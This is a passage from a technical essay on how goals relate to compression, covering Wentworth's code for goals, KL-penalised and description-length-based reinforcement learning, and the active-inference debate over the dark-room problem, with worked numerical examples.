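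In a review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang raised the possibility of merging the two distributions. He observed that machine-learning engineers usually fit a model to the world, while Wentworth's agent fits the world to a model. He suggested that an agent that did both might start with a "wrong" prediction that the world is already as it wants, and then make the prediction come true. He asked whether this was the idea behind predictive processing, a family of theories that the brain works mainly by predicting its input. He had never understood why people who only wanted to predict well wouldn't sit in a dark room. He thought they might start out predicting a desirable world and be too poor at learning to correct the prediction, so that they have to change the world instead, though he wasn't sure he believed this.

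The parcel example shows why the learning has to be poor. Suppose the robot uses M as its forecast and treats the weights 1, 2 and 8 as counts of how often it has seen each outcome. Each day the parcel stays in the corridor adds one to the corridor's count. After eight such days the counts are 9, 2 and 8, so the corridor has the shortest code and the robot no longer has a reason to climb the stairs. A merged distribution can keep expressing a goal only if something prevents ordinary experience from overwriting it. Wentworth's M never changes, so his agent doesn't have this problem. Another commenter, mattmacdermott, pointed out that active inference, a theory of behaviour based on the free-energy principle, also represents preferences as a probability distribution and scores plans with the same expression.

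### Objections to the equivalence

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that many utility functions have no upper limit, while no description can be shorter than zero bits. If each extra paperclip adds one unit of utility, there is no best state, but every code has a shortest codeword. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it. A world with room for 10^100 paperclips might take 10^101 bits to describe before optimisation and one bit after.

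Wentworth dealt with the infinite case by taking a limit. Suppose there can be at most nine paperclips. Describing a state with none then takes about 10 bits, and describing a state with nine takes about 1. If there can be at most 999, the same two states take about 1,000 and 991 bits, so the difference is still nine bits. As the cap rises, every description grows without limit, but the differences in length stay the same. Wentworth therefore keeps the weights without dividing them by their sum, which statisticians call an improper distribution. This preserves the agent's ranking of states, but no one could use the result as a code to write a state down.

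An upper limit on utility doesn't always avoid the problem. Wentworth gives the example of an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to every whole number of paperclips. This produces infinitely many equal weights, so their sum is infinite. Ortega and Braun state their version for any countable set of outcomes with bounded desirability, but this example shows that the sum must also be finite.

Wentworth splits the expected length into entropy and KL divergence, and suggests that when the entropy is fixed, the agent is making the world look as much like M as possible. An anonymous commenter objected that an agent with full control would bring about the best state with certainty, which leaves no entropy. In the parcel example, encoding that state takes 0.46 bits, while reproducing M exactly, with the parcel left in the corridor one day in eleven, would take 1.10 bits on average. Wentworth agreed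 that the agent isn't balancing the two terms, and added that the KL divergence determines which state it chooses.

Wentworth gives two reasons for treating entropy as fixed. Thermodynamics may prevent the agent from reducing it, or we can redefine the state so that it stays constant. Suppose an agent decides whether a coin or a die will settle some outcome. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and the die has 2.58. If both are thrown and the description includes both results, the entropy is 3.58 bits whichever the agent chooses. M assigns equal probability to all the added results, so they lengthen every description by the same amount and don't affect the choice. Edouard Harris worked out a general version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. The redefinition is mathematically sound, but it makes the world's resemblance to M depend partly on what we include in the description.

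The commenter localdeity questioned whether optimisation has much to do with compression. In a world with 2^100 possible states, an agent might dislike a random quarter of them and like the rest. Specifying one state out of all of them takes 100 bits, and specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58. The agent can therefore get everything it wants while shortening the description by only 0.42 bits.

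Wentworth replied that this is the right result, because the agent's target is very large, so it is easy to hit and interferes with few other agents. He added that the size of a gain in utility is meaningful only in comparison with other gains under the same utility function. But localdeity's next example included such comparisons. If the agent likes some of its favoured states twice as much as others, giving the disliked states a utility of 0 expresses different preferences from giving them −100. Another example was a wall of 100 pigeonholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth answered that the energy could have served the agent's goals elsewhere, so a full description of the world has to include it.

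Part of the disagreement comes from counting different bits. The figure of 0.42 measures how much the set of possible states shrinks. Under Wentworth's code, with utilities of 0 and 1, a disliked state takes one bit more than a liked one, so moving from a random state to a liked one saves a quarter of a bit on average. If the disliked states had a utility of −100, the same move would save about 25 bits, although the set would shrink by the same amount. localdeity's example therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does count against using the fall in the number of possible states to measure how much an agent has achieved.

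### The cost of departing from a habit

A code can also describe actions. Suppose an agent has a default policy π₀, which gives the probability of each action when it acts out of habit. If it follows a different policy π, recording its actions with a code designed for the default takes KL(π ‖ π₀) more bits on average than the best code for π would. A designer can charge the agent λ units of reward for each extra bit, so that it maximises

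expected reward − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

For a single choice, the best policy multiplies each default probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = π₀(a) × 2^(r(a)/λ) / Z

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, solve this formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

λ log₂ Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent can't change the term on the left, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

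Suppose the robot turns back at the stairs 90% of the time by default. Turning back gives no reward and climbing gives 3 units. If the penalty is 1 unit of reward per bit, the weights are 0.9 × 1 for turning back and 0.1 × 8 for climbing, so the robot climbs 47% of the time. It climbs 88% of the time if the penalty is half a unit per bit, and 18% if it is 3 units. Where actions have later consequences, the same formula holds, but r(a) becomes the reward plus the value of everything that follows, minus later penalties. Engineers use this kind of penalty when they train language models.

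The formula also shows how such an agent differs from Wentworth's. If the default gave equal probability to the three places where the parcel could end up, and the penalty were one unit per bit, the robot would choose them with probabilities 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, exactly as in M. Without the penalty, the robot would choose the workshop every time.

The penalty is small for habitual actions and doesn't depend on how well the agent predicts its observations. If the robot's habit is to drive straight ahead, the penalty is almost zero for driving straight into a room it has never seen, and much larger for making a U-turn in the corridor it knows best.

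*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an especially simple default, the long-run frequency of each action across all situations. The average penalty is then the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much knowing the situation reduces uncertainty about what the agent will do. Suppose the robot knows its route perfectly, and turns left at half of the junctions and right at the others. The penalty is still one bit per turn, because the default ignores which junction the robot is at. The paper also interprets this penalty as extra reaction time.

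### Minimum description length control

*Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent learn its default policy. It proposes that an agent with many tasks should compress the actions that solve them. A control policy chooses the actions, and the default policy summarises what the control policy has learned. The agent trains the control policy on a task, with a penalty for differing from the default, and stores the resulting actions. It then trains the default to imitate those actions, with a complexity penalty that removes parameters the default doesn't need. The paper's algorithm for sequential tasks swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, so the formula for π* doesn't give its exact optimum.

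They tested the method in a simulated building with four connected rooms. In one experiment, the goal was somewhere in two of the rooms for 20,000 episodes and then somewhere in the other two for another 20,000. In another, a cue marked which of two corners held the reward, and later began to mark the empty corner instead. They compared agents by regret, the total reward lost relative to an ideal agent, after each change:

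| Default policy | Regret with new goals | Regret with reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 ± 17,600 | 88,000 ± 16,400 |
| Learned, no complexity penalty | 177,000 ± 11,100 | 104,000 ± 22,000 |
| Learned, goal hidden by the designers | 123,000 ± 25,100 | 76,900 ± 28,900 |
| Learned, with complexity penalty | 108,000 ± 24,400 | 51,100 ± 17,000 |

The ranges are standard errors. The agent with the complexity penalty did much better than the one without it, but its lead over the agent whose designers hid the goal is too small to be reliable. Without the penalty, the default copied the control policy, including its bias towards the old goals. With the penalty, the default learned to ignore the goal and head for the nearest door. The default and control policies then differed most in the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal, so the agent's penalty for departing from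 its default was largest there.

The method also reduced regret in simulations where agents practised several tasks together, by about 10% for a two-legged walker and 6% for a pole on a cart, compared with a standard learner. A bad habit could prevent later learning, as when an agent without the complexity penalty first learned to balance the pole and then never learned to swing it up from below. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes tasks arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which is unrealistic outside the laboratory.

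Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, later used the method to model habit and deliberate control. They trained an agent to reach whichever of two goals they requested, and requested one more often. When they removed the control policy, the agent went to the more common goal regardless of the request. They also trained an agent on the Stroop task, where the word "red" might appear in blue ink and the agent must sometimes give the word and sometimes the ink colour. The agent had more practice at reading the words, so its default was to read. When it could choose between two sets of colour-naming trials, it preferred the set in which word and ink conflicted less often.

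A code for actions can therefore influence which situations an agent seeks. The Stroop agent preferred trials in which its habit gave the right answer, which were not necessarily the trials it could predict best. A robot with the same objective might avoid a familiar junction where the delivery list sends it a different way each day, and prefer an unfamiliar corridor with no turnings.

### Compressible sequences of actions

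Walking repeats the same few movements, and a penalty on each action separately can miss this repetition. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) rewards agents for sequences of actions that compress well. One agent trains a neural network to predict its next action from its recent ones, and is penalised for departing from the prediction. This is the KL penalty again, with a default policy that depends on the agent's recent actions but not its surroundings. Another agent compresses its actions with LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program, and is penalised for the length that each new action adds to the compressed file.

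The researchers trained both agents on eight simulated movement tasks. The LZ4 agent learned faster than the standard methods on most of the tasks, and often ended with higher rewards. It lost this advantage when its actions were rounded so coarsely that LZ4 couldn't distinguish good sequences from bad, or so finely that no sequence repeated. The agent with the neural network earned only about three quarters as much reward as the LZ4 agent on several tasks, but it got the most reward per bit of information on five of the eight. It sometimes held a joint still for a whole episode, which made its movements easier to predict.

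Saanum and colleagues note that their objective gives an agent a reason to visit states where its own actions will be predictable, for example by moving back and forth between the same few states. These agents may therefore also come to prefer certain surroundings, but only because of what they do there. The researchers also point out that a powerful enough network could learn to predict very complicated sequences, and suggest penalising the agent for the length of the network's description. The same problem arose with room B, where an agent that left out the bits of its model could count any learnable pattern as zero bits.

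Later work has changed what the code covers. *Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) finds groups of actions that often occur together and lets the agent choose each group as a single action, which shortens the agent's sequences without rewarding compression directly. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that past actions alone predict the next one poorly, so their predictor also uses the states before and after each action. They report more regular movements, higher rewards and more resistance to noise on simulated walking and running tasks. But a predictor given the state after an action can often infer the action from its effect, so an irregular sequence could also have a short description under this code.

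*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rounded both the states an agent passed through and its actions to one decimal place, then compressed them with bzip2, another file-compression program. The paper's agents produced the smallest files on average, and their movements were highly cyclical. Because these files include states, they are similar to the robot's log of camera images, and an agent can shorten them by returning to the same places as well as by repeating the same movements.

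## Free energy, active inference and the dark-room objection

Active inference, which one of Wentworth's commenters compared with his goal code, represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over what it will observe. It is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Critics soon asked why an animal that wanted to avoid surprise wouldn't stay in a dark, empty room. The answer depends on which quantity the agent minimises and how it acquired the distribution that represents its wants.

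### Variational free energy

An agent with a realistic world model usually can't calculate its surprise. If the robot hears a hum from behind the workshop door, the probability of that hum is a sum over everything that could have caused it, and there are too many possible causes to add up. Instead, the robot can hold a distribution B(s) over hidden states s, such as whether the lathe is running, and calculate

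F = Σ B(s) log₂ [B(s) / Q(o, s)]

where Q(o, s) is the probability that its world model gives to the observation o and the state s together. This is the variational free energy. Since Q(o, s) equals Q(o) × Q(s | o), we can also write it as

F = −log₂ Q(o) + KL(B(s) ‖ Q(s | o))

The logarithm is the surprise of the observation. The KL divergence measures how far the robot's beliefs are from those that Bayes' rule would give it. The divergence is never negative, so free energy can't be lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the robot's beliefs match the ones from Bayes' rule exactly.

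Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, give another arrangement of the same terms, complexity minus accuracy:

F = KL(B(s) ‖ Q(s)) − Σ B(s) log₂ Q(o | s)

Complexity is the distance between the robot's current beliefs and those it held before the observation. Accuracy is high when the current beliefs make the observation probable.

Suppose the robot thinks the lathe is equally likely to be on or off, and its model gives a hum a probability of 90% if the lathe is on and 10% if it is off. The surprise of a hum is 1 bit. If the robot hears one and keeps its old beliefs, the free energy is 1.737 bits. Perception lowers the free energy by updating those beliefs. When the robot raises the probability that the lathe is on to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires, complexity rises from 0 to 0.531 bits, but the average number of bits needed to describe the hum falls from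 1.737 to 0.469, so the total falls to 1 bit. No further change of belief can lower it, because free energy can't be less than the surprise, which is fixed once the robot has heard the hum.

The robot can lower its later free energy by acting to change what it hears next. If its model gives silence a 95% probability in the corridor, the robot can drive there, where each silent moment will have a surprise of only 0.07 bits.

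### Expected free energy

Variational free energy requires an observation, so an agent can't use it to rank plans whose results lie in the future. In active inference, the agent instead ranks plans by their expected free energy, which compares two distributions. The forecast, Q(o | a), is the probability the agent assigns to observing o if it follows plan a. The prior preference, T(o), is higher for observations the agent wants more. An animal that wants to eat assigns a high T to the feeling of a full stomach, even if it expects to feel full only rarely.

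In one common form, expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity:

G(a) = KL(Q(o | a) ‖ T(o)) + Σ Q(s | a) H(Q(o | s))

Risk is the KL divergence of the forecast from the prior preference. Ambiguity is the average randomness that would remain in the observations if the agent knew the hidden state. A dirty camera lens raises ambiguity because the same corridor then produces many different images.

The other common form is minus the information gain, minus the expected log preference:

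G(a) = −(information gain) − Σ Q(o | a) log₂ T(o)

Information gain is the amount that the agent expects to learn about the hidden states. The two forms agree because the entropy of a forecast is the sum of the ambiguity, which is the noise, and the information gain. The risk equals minus this entropy, minus the expected log preference. Adding the ambiguity to the risk cancels the noise and leaves minus the information gain, minus the expected log preference.

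The sign of this term strongly affects behaviour. The robot that minimised the length of its log scored a new room lower for the information it expected to get there, while an active-inference agent scores it higher. So despite its name, expected free energy is not the surprise an agent expects to experience.

### A hungry agent

Suppose an agent can spend the day in a dark room, where it always ends up hungry, or go foraging, which feeds it 60% of the time. The agent directly senses whether it is hungry, so there is no ambiguity and the expected free energy equals the risk. Its prior preference assigns a 90% probability to being fed.

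For the dark room, the risk is log₂(1 / 0.1), or 3.32 bits. For foraging, it is 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1), or 0.45 bits, so the agent goes foraging. The other form gives the same figure for foraging, which scores 1.42 bits against the preference alone. The agent doesn't know beforehand whether it will find food, so it also gains 0.97 bits of information, and subtracting that leaves 0.45. If we set the information gain to zero, the scores are 3.32 bits for the dark room and 1.42 for foraging, so the agent still forages.

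Now suppose the agent learned its prior preference from a life spent in the dark room, where it was hungry 99% of the time.

| Prior preference | Dark room (bits) | Foraging (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% fed | 3.32 | 0.45 | Forage |
| 99% hungry | 0.01 | 3.02 | Stay in the room |

The agent's forecasts and formula are the same in both rows, so the source of the prior decides the result. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* applies the same reasoning to animals, treating a long stay in the dark as unexpected for a human body, though perhaps not for a bat's.

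With these forecasts, the agent forages whenever its prior preference assigns being fed a probability above about 25%. Suppose this probability starts at 90%, as if the agent had already observed nine fed days and one hungry one, and the agent updates it like any other forecast. After 27 hungry days locked in the dark room, the probability falls below 25%, and the agent will stay when the door opens.

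The notation in some papers has made this easy to overlook. Champion and colleagues complain that these papers write both the preference and the model's own prediction of observations as P(o). They quote a 2019 paper in which Thomas Parr and Friston compare an active-inference agent to a crooked scientist who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes, and equate the agent's preference with the evidence for its model. Champion and colleagues reject this and give the preference its own distribution.

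### The 2012 dialogue

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If agents measure surprise by how often they have received each kind of raw sensory data, their best policy is to go to the nearest dark room and stay there. If they can measure it against any interpretation of the world, we can always find one that makes their behaviour unsurprising, so the theory becomes true by definition.

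Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room has low entropy, but an agent whose model predicts a varied, stimulating world will find the room surprising and leave. He points out that animals that evolved in caves are at home in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2013) dismisses the dark-room problem as a misapprehension on the same grounds.

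Friston's answer is right about surprise, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent leaves. Darkness has no entropy, so any surprise in a dark room comes from the KL divergence, which learning removes. Suppose an agent has seen 99 bright scenes and one dark one, and predicts from those frequencies. Its first look at the dark room has 6.64 bits of surprise. After 98 looks, the next has 1 bit, and the figure keeps falling. Eventually the agent may find the world outside more surprising. For Friston's answer to work over a long stay, something must prevent the agent from learning to expect darkness, and he relies on evolution for this.

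Thornton replies with four imaginary camera robots that film a football match. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of the picture, but they calculate probabilities differently. One expects the colours that stadium lighting usually produces, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another uses the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third finds untextured colour improbable and wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton's point is that we can't predict what a surprise-minimising robot will do until we know how it assigns probabilities.

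Clark thinks natural selection would narrow the choice of surprise measures, because robots with unsuitable ones would not survive. Friston goes further and claims that for any given environment, a single model has the lowest average free energy. Clark finds this hard to believe, because many kinds of animal live successfully in different ways in the same wood. Friston also accepts that his account contains a tautology, which he calls deliberate. In the dialogue he compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

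Selection explains why few animals have priors that would keep them in a dark room, since most animals with such priors would have starved. But this explanation is about populations. To predict whether a particular animal will leave, we need to know its prior, and if we infer that prior from the fact that the animal left, we can't use it to explain why the animal left.

### Why the prior doesn't learn

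In *The Problems with Prediction* (2017), Sims argues that people have conflated several objections under the name "dark room". One is that minimising surprise seems to require minimising all stimulation. Friston's point about models answers this objection. Another is that even an agent with a suitable model would seek only what it expects, which leaves unexplained play, exploration and the ability to take advantage of unexpected good fortune. A third is that each repair to the theory brings it closer to a tautology.

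Sims borrows an example of unexpected good fortune from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unusual for her. An agent that learned its preferences from how often things had happened to it would have to refuse, just as the agent raised in the dark room refuses to forage. Sims defends the theory by arguing that the woman also has deeper priors, such as the expectation that she will obtain food and other resources, and that the ticket fulfils these.

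The explanation therefore depends on the deeper priors. Sims observes that many of them can't come from an animal's own experience, because different species share the same surroundings and want different things. They must therefore be innate. But if the brain stores an innate prior in the same way as its other expectations, it ought to correct that prior whenever experience contradicts it.

Sims's solution is that the body itself can hold a prior. Cyanobacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, and a chemical clock keeps the two incompatible processes apart. The clock runs on a cycle of roughly 24 hours even without daylight to set it, and a build-up of phosphate at the wrong time resets it. We can describe the cycle as the bacterium's prior and the build-up as a prediction error. The example shows how a living thing can keep an expectation that its recent experience contradicts.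 But biologists had already described the clock as a feedback mechanism, and Sims concedes that the vocabulary of prediction may be useful mainly for suggesting and constraining more specific hypotheses.

### Novelty, play and culture

Innate expectations of food explain why a hungry animal leaves the dark room, but not why a well-fed person climbs a mountain. Clark (2017) distinguishes three versions of the objection in *A nice surprise?*. In the Death Trap, the agent starves in the dark. In the Boredom Trap, it stays alive but seeks only what it expects. In the Merely Modest Exploration Trap, it explores when this will improve its later predictions, but never for the sake of novelty.

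Clark admits that the easy way out of these traps, saying that an agent has a prior for exploring, explains little. A result that the statistician Lawrence Brown proved in 1981 implies that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors. Clark looks for a more substantial explanation in the body. The brain predicts signals from the gut, the blood and other organs as well as from the eyes and ears, and gives some prediction errors more weight than others. An animal with low blood sugar gives more weight to errors about food. Scientists can measure such signals independently of what the animal does next, so this explains hunger better than just saying that animals expect to eat.

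An agent might escape the Merely Modest Exploration Trap if it optimised something else. Little and Sommer, whose maze-learning agents minimised missing information, proposed in 2013 that agents should maximise the information shared between their internal model and their sensations. Such an agent would look for complicated but predictable surroundings. Clark objects that it might spend its life arranging coloured tiles into ever larger patterns and learning to predict each one. An endless supply of easy puzzles on a screen would similarly trap an agent that seeks steady improvement in its predictions. He concludes that any goal stated purely in terms of information has its own version of the dark room.

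Clark's own answer is that culture keeps people's surroundings from becoming fully predictable, because they keep producing new music, theories and games. A pianist or mathematician who is only trying to reduce prediction errors must therefore deal with new ones. This explains how someone could keep meeting novelty without seeking it, but not why people make or choose new things when they could repeat the old ones. Clark accepts that most of the explanation here comes from social and intellectual history, so minimising prediction error explains much less than its advocates had claimed.

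Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, also accept Friston's answer but consider it incomplete, and ask why exploring should feel good. They propose that people are sensitive to whether their prediction errors are falling faster or slower than expected. Someone who finds a conversation in a second language unexpectedly easy feels pleasure. Someone on crutches with a broken leg reduces errors more slowly than before and feels frustrated. A large error can therefore be welcome if the agent expects to resolve it quickly.

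This comes closer to explaining curiosity than a prior for curiosity does, because it distinguishes the novelties that should please an agent from those that should bore it. But improvement is a different quantity from total surprise. Among the four rooms, the agent that minimised its total surprise chose the silent room D, while the one rewarded for improvement chose room B. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that reducing errors faster serves the long-run goal, because an agent that deals with its errors quickly does better than one that deals with them slowly. That is true when both agents face the same errors, but it gives neither a reason to seek out more.

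### The exchange of 2019 and 2020

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (2019), Baltieri and Buckley define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the weighted sum of its prediction errors. They trace the paradox largely to the assumption, from traditional cognitive science, that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent that uses its model for control can do well with an inaccurate one. For example, a model that always predicts a full stomach is wrong during a famine, but it keeps the animal looking for food. The prior therefore need not be updated to match the data. But the "prediction" is then a target, and its origin still has to be explained.

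Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, revived the objection a year later in *The Dark Room Problem*. They point out that hunger alone doesn't answer it. A person lying in the dark can predict very accurately that she will get hungrier and hungrier, so if she only wants her predictions to be right, she has no reason to get up and eat.

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in dark rooms, but they doubt that this explains anything. They compare this reasoning to that of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who attributed behaviour to reinforcement. When people talked to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner concluded that they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could cover any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the prediction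 theory faces the same dilemma. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, no behaviour could count against the theory.

They also ask why an agent that predicts it will drink should drink, when it could stop making that prediction instead. If the agent couldn't revise "I drink when I'm thirsty", it would have to drink. But people who are fasting or on hunger strike seem to revise predictions of this kind. We could add an exception for every such case, but the prediction would then be little more than a list of what people do.

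Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that agents must begin with more confidence in good outcomes than the evidence supports. How long this confidence lasts depends on its precision, which is the weight the agent gives a prediction or an error according to its estimated reliability. The body's expectation of adequate blood sugar has a high innate precision, so it persists through a famine and keeps the animal foraging. A hunger striker temporarily gives higher precision to a political expectation. If a child who thinks she is brilliant at maths does badly, she may revise that idea, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief.

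Precision does explain why the prior fails to learn. In the hunger example, the agent that gave its 90% preference the weight of ten days' experience lost it after 27 days in the dark. With the weight of 10,000 days, the change would take about 73 years. But precision explains behaviour only if someone can measure it before the behaviour occurs. Van de Cruys and colleagues give one promising case, in which experimenters changed how confidently people expected a placebo to relieve their pain, and the relief changed too. They offer no comparable measurement for the hunger striker. If the only evidence that her political expectation had the higher precision is that she didn't eat, the explanation has the fault Sun and Firestone complained of.

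Sun and Firestone argue in their answer, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that "optimism" assumes the desires it was supposed to replace. For most people, a feast with friends is an optimistic prediction, but for an ascetic, an optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. We can tell which prediction is optimistic only by knowing what the person wants. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes the related criticism that an agent which expected to sit in the dark and sought out a dark room would be just as optimistic in this sense, though few people would call it optimistic.

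Sun and Firestone then add to the room a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that controls the temperature. This Homeostatic Room meets all the body's expectations about itself. They think people would still leave. Innate expectations about blood sugar and warmth can't explain this, so the theory would need further priors for friendship, hiking and whatever else makes people leave.

Their other new argument concerns predictions that people hope to prove wrong. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash or ask friends to watch her. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, her prediction should make her drink more. This is a serious problem for a theory with only one kind of prediction. Expected free energy avoids it, because her forecast can give heavy drinking a high probability while her prior preference gives it a low one. She then looks for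 a plan that would change the forecast, such as leaving her bank card at home. But an agent with separate distributions for what it expects and what it wants effectively has beliefs and desires, so this defence gives up the claim that prediction can replace both.

In a second reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Anil Seth, Beren Millidge, Christopher Buckley and Alexander Tschantz argue that an agent which minimises long-term prediction error, as measured by expected free energy, will act out of curiosity and so leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and why a terminally ill patient would take the exciting trip she had always planned when she has little time left to use what she learns. The four rooms raise a further doubt, because a long horizon led the surprise minimiser from room A to room B, but nothing led it out of room D, where it was never surprised.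 The curiosity Seth and colleagues describe has to come from the information-gain term in expected free energy, and researchers dispute whether the free-energy principle supplies that term.

Klein sided with Sun and Firestone, who had used his earlier argument about hunger. He added that a theory can match everything an organism does and still be wrong about how the organism does it, just as rival theories of grammar can permit the same sentences while only one describes what goes on in speakers' heads.

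### Does expected free energy follow from the principle?

The obvious way to apply variational free energy to the future is to average it over the observations that a plan should bring. If the agent assumes that it will interpret each observation correctly, the average complexity is how far it expects its beliefs to move, which is the information gain. The average inaccuracy is the ambiguity. Their sum is the entropy of the forecast, or the surprise that the agent expects. In the hunger example, the expected surprise is 0 bits for the dark room and 0.97 bits for foraging, so an agent that minimised it would stay in the room and starve.

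Adding the prior preference and reversing the sign of the information gain turns this quantity into expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined the sign reversal in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). They extended variational free energy to future observations in what they regard as the natural way, with preferences included, and found that the result discourages exploration. They concluded that exploration doesn't follow directly from minimising free energy into the future. An agent that minimises expected free energy still explores, but it does so because someone chose a formula that rewards information.

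Champion and colleagues find the foundations of expected free energy only partly settled. They count four formulas for it in the literature. Besides the two given above, one measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, and another combines the entropy of the forecast states with an expected energy. If we define expected free energy as risk over states plus ambiguity, we can derive it from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time, but only the energy formula follows from this definition. If we define it as risk over observations plus ambiguity, the version that rewards information gain, we can recover all four formulas, two of them as upper bounds, but nobody has yet rigorously justified this definition.

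Recovering all four also requires the agent's preferences to use the same relation between states and observations as its world model, which limits what the agent can prefer. In the paper's example, each of two states produces its usual observation 60% of the time and the other observation 40%. Suppose the states are being fed and being hungry, and the observations are the readings of an unreliable gauge. An agent can't consistently prefer to see "fed" 80% of the time, because even if it were always fed, the gauge would show this only 60% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives a preference of 200% for being fed and −100% for being hungry. Champion and colleagues stress that this causes no trouble for programs that use preferences over states alone or observations alone. However, it means that results about one formula may not carry over to another.

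In 2023, Friston and others started instead from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. In these systems, observations reveal the hidden states, the ambiguity vanishes, and the different formulas agree. Champion and colleagues report that this derivation makes the ambiguity term redundant for such systems, but that Friston keeps it in practice so that simulated agents will look for unambiguous surroundings. This is a reasonable design choice, but it leaves open whether the formula holds in a noisy world, where an agent has the most use for it.

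### Goals under another name

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objects to the whole approach in *Why I'm Not Into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He regards the principle as a tautology, and argues that a tautology is worth using only if it helps people to think. One of his examples is a thermostat, which can be said to predict a constant temperature and use the heater to make the prediction come true. If the switch sticks a little, or two thermostats control one heater, an engineer who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can easily work out what will happen, while thinking in terms of prediction only makes this harder. Byrnes makes the same point about animals that learn from rewards. He also complains that writers on the free-energy principle blur the difference between what a system explicitly predicts and what it merely acts as if it predicted.

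Van de Cruys and colleagues had already answered a similar complaint from Sun and Firestone by arguing that it is also circular to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. Their theory, they say, at least offers an account of how people acquire goals and give them up, through the same Bayesian learning that changes their other expectations. They also claim that the theory is testable, because once we specify an organism's body, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Seth and colleagues make the more modest defence that the principle helps people to produce testable hypotheses.

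The reply works against anyone who explains an action by inventing a desire to perform it. It is less effective against Byrnes, because a feedback controller or a reward-learning algorithm is a specific mechanism with its own consequences. The promised test also depends on the clause about initial expectations, which determines whether the agent eats in the hunger example.

Richard Ngo's comparison is more favourable to active inference. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he looks for a theory that applies equally well to the parts of a mind, to people and to organisations, and considers active inference and expected-utility theory as starting points. Expected-utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate. Ngo observes that people build both from the same concepts, so a change in the concepts changes both. Active inference accounts for this better because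 it represents beliefs and goals alike as predictions. He doesn't think either theory is adequate as it stands, and suggests modelling an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals.

The theories can also lead to different actions. Suppose one plan always feeds the agent and another feeds it nine days in ten, and the prior preference is again 90% fed. If we treat the logarithm of the preference as a utility, the expected-utility agent chooses the certain meals, because their expected utility is −0.15 bits, against −0.47 for the other plan. The active-inference agent chooses the plan that leaves it hungry one day in ten, because that plan matches its preference exactly and so has no risk, while the certain meals have a risk of 0.15 bits. The disagreement disappears if the preference is strong enough. With a preference of 99% fed, the certain meals have a risk of 0.01 bits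 and the other plan 0.21, so both agents choose the certain meals.

### Active inference and the shortest description

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) contains a sentence that could summarise the argument about the robot's log: "If you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises". The mathematics overlaps too, since the complexity and inaccuracy terms in free energy correspond to the bits for a hypothesis and the bits for the data given that hypothesis. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston traces free energy in statistics to 1993 work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp on keeping neural networks simple by minimising the description length of their weights.

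Active inference adds a preference that can differ from the forecast, and a reward for information. To see what each contributes, we send an active-inference agent to the four rooms for 100 steps. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The agent knows everything about the rooms except the eight bits of the pattern in room B. The table gives the expected free energy in bits.

| Prior preference at each step | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
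|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 equally | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% zeros | 300.5 | 165.7 | 173.7 | 15.2 |
| 90% ones | 46.9 | 165.7 | 173.7 | 332.2 |

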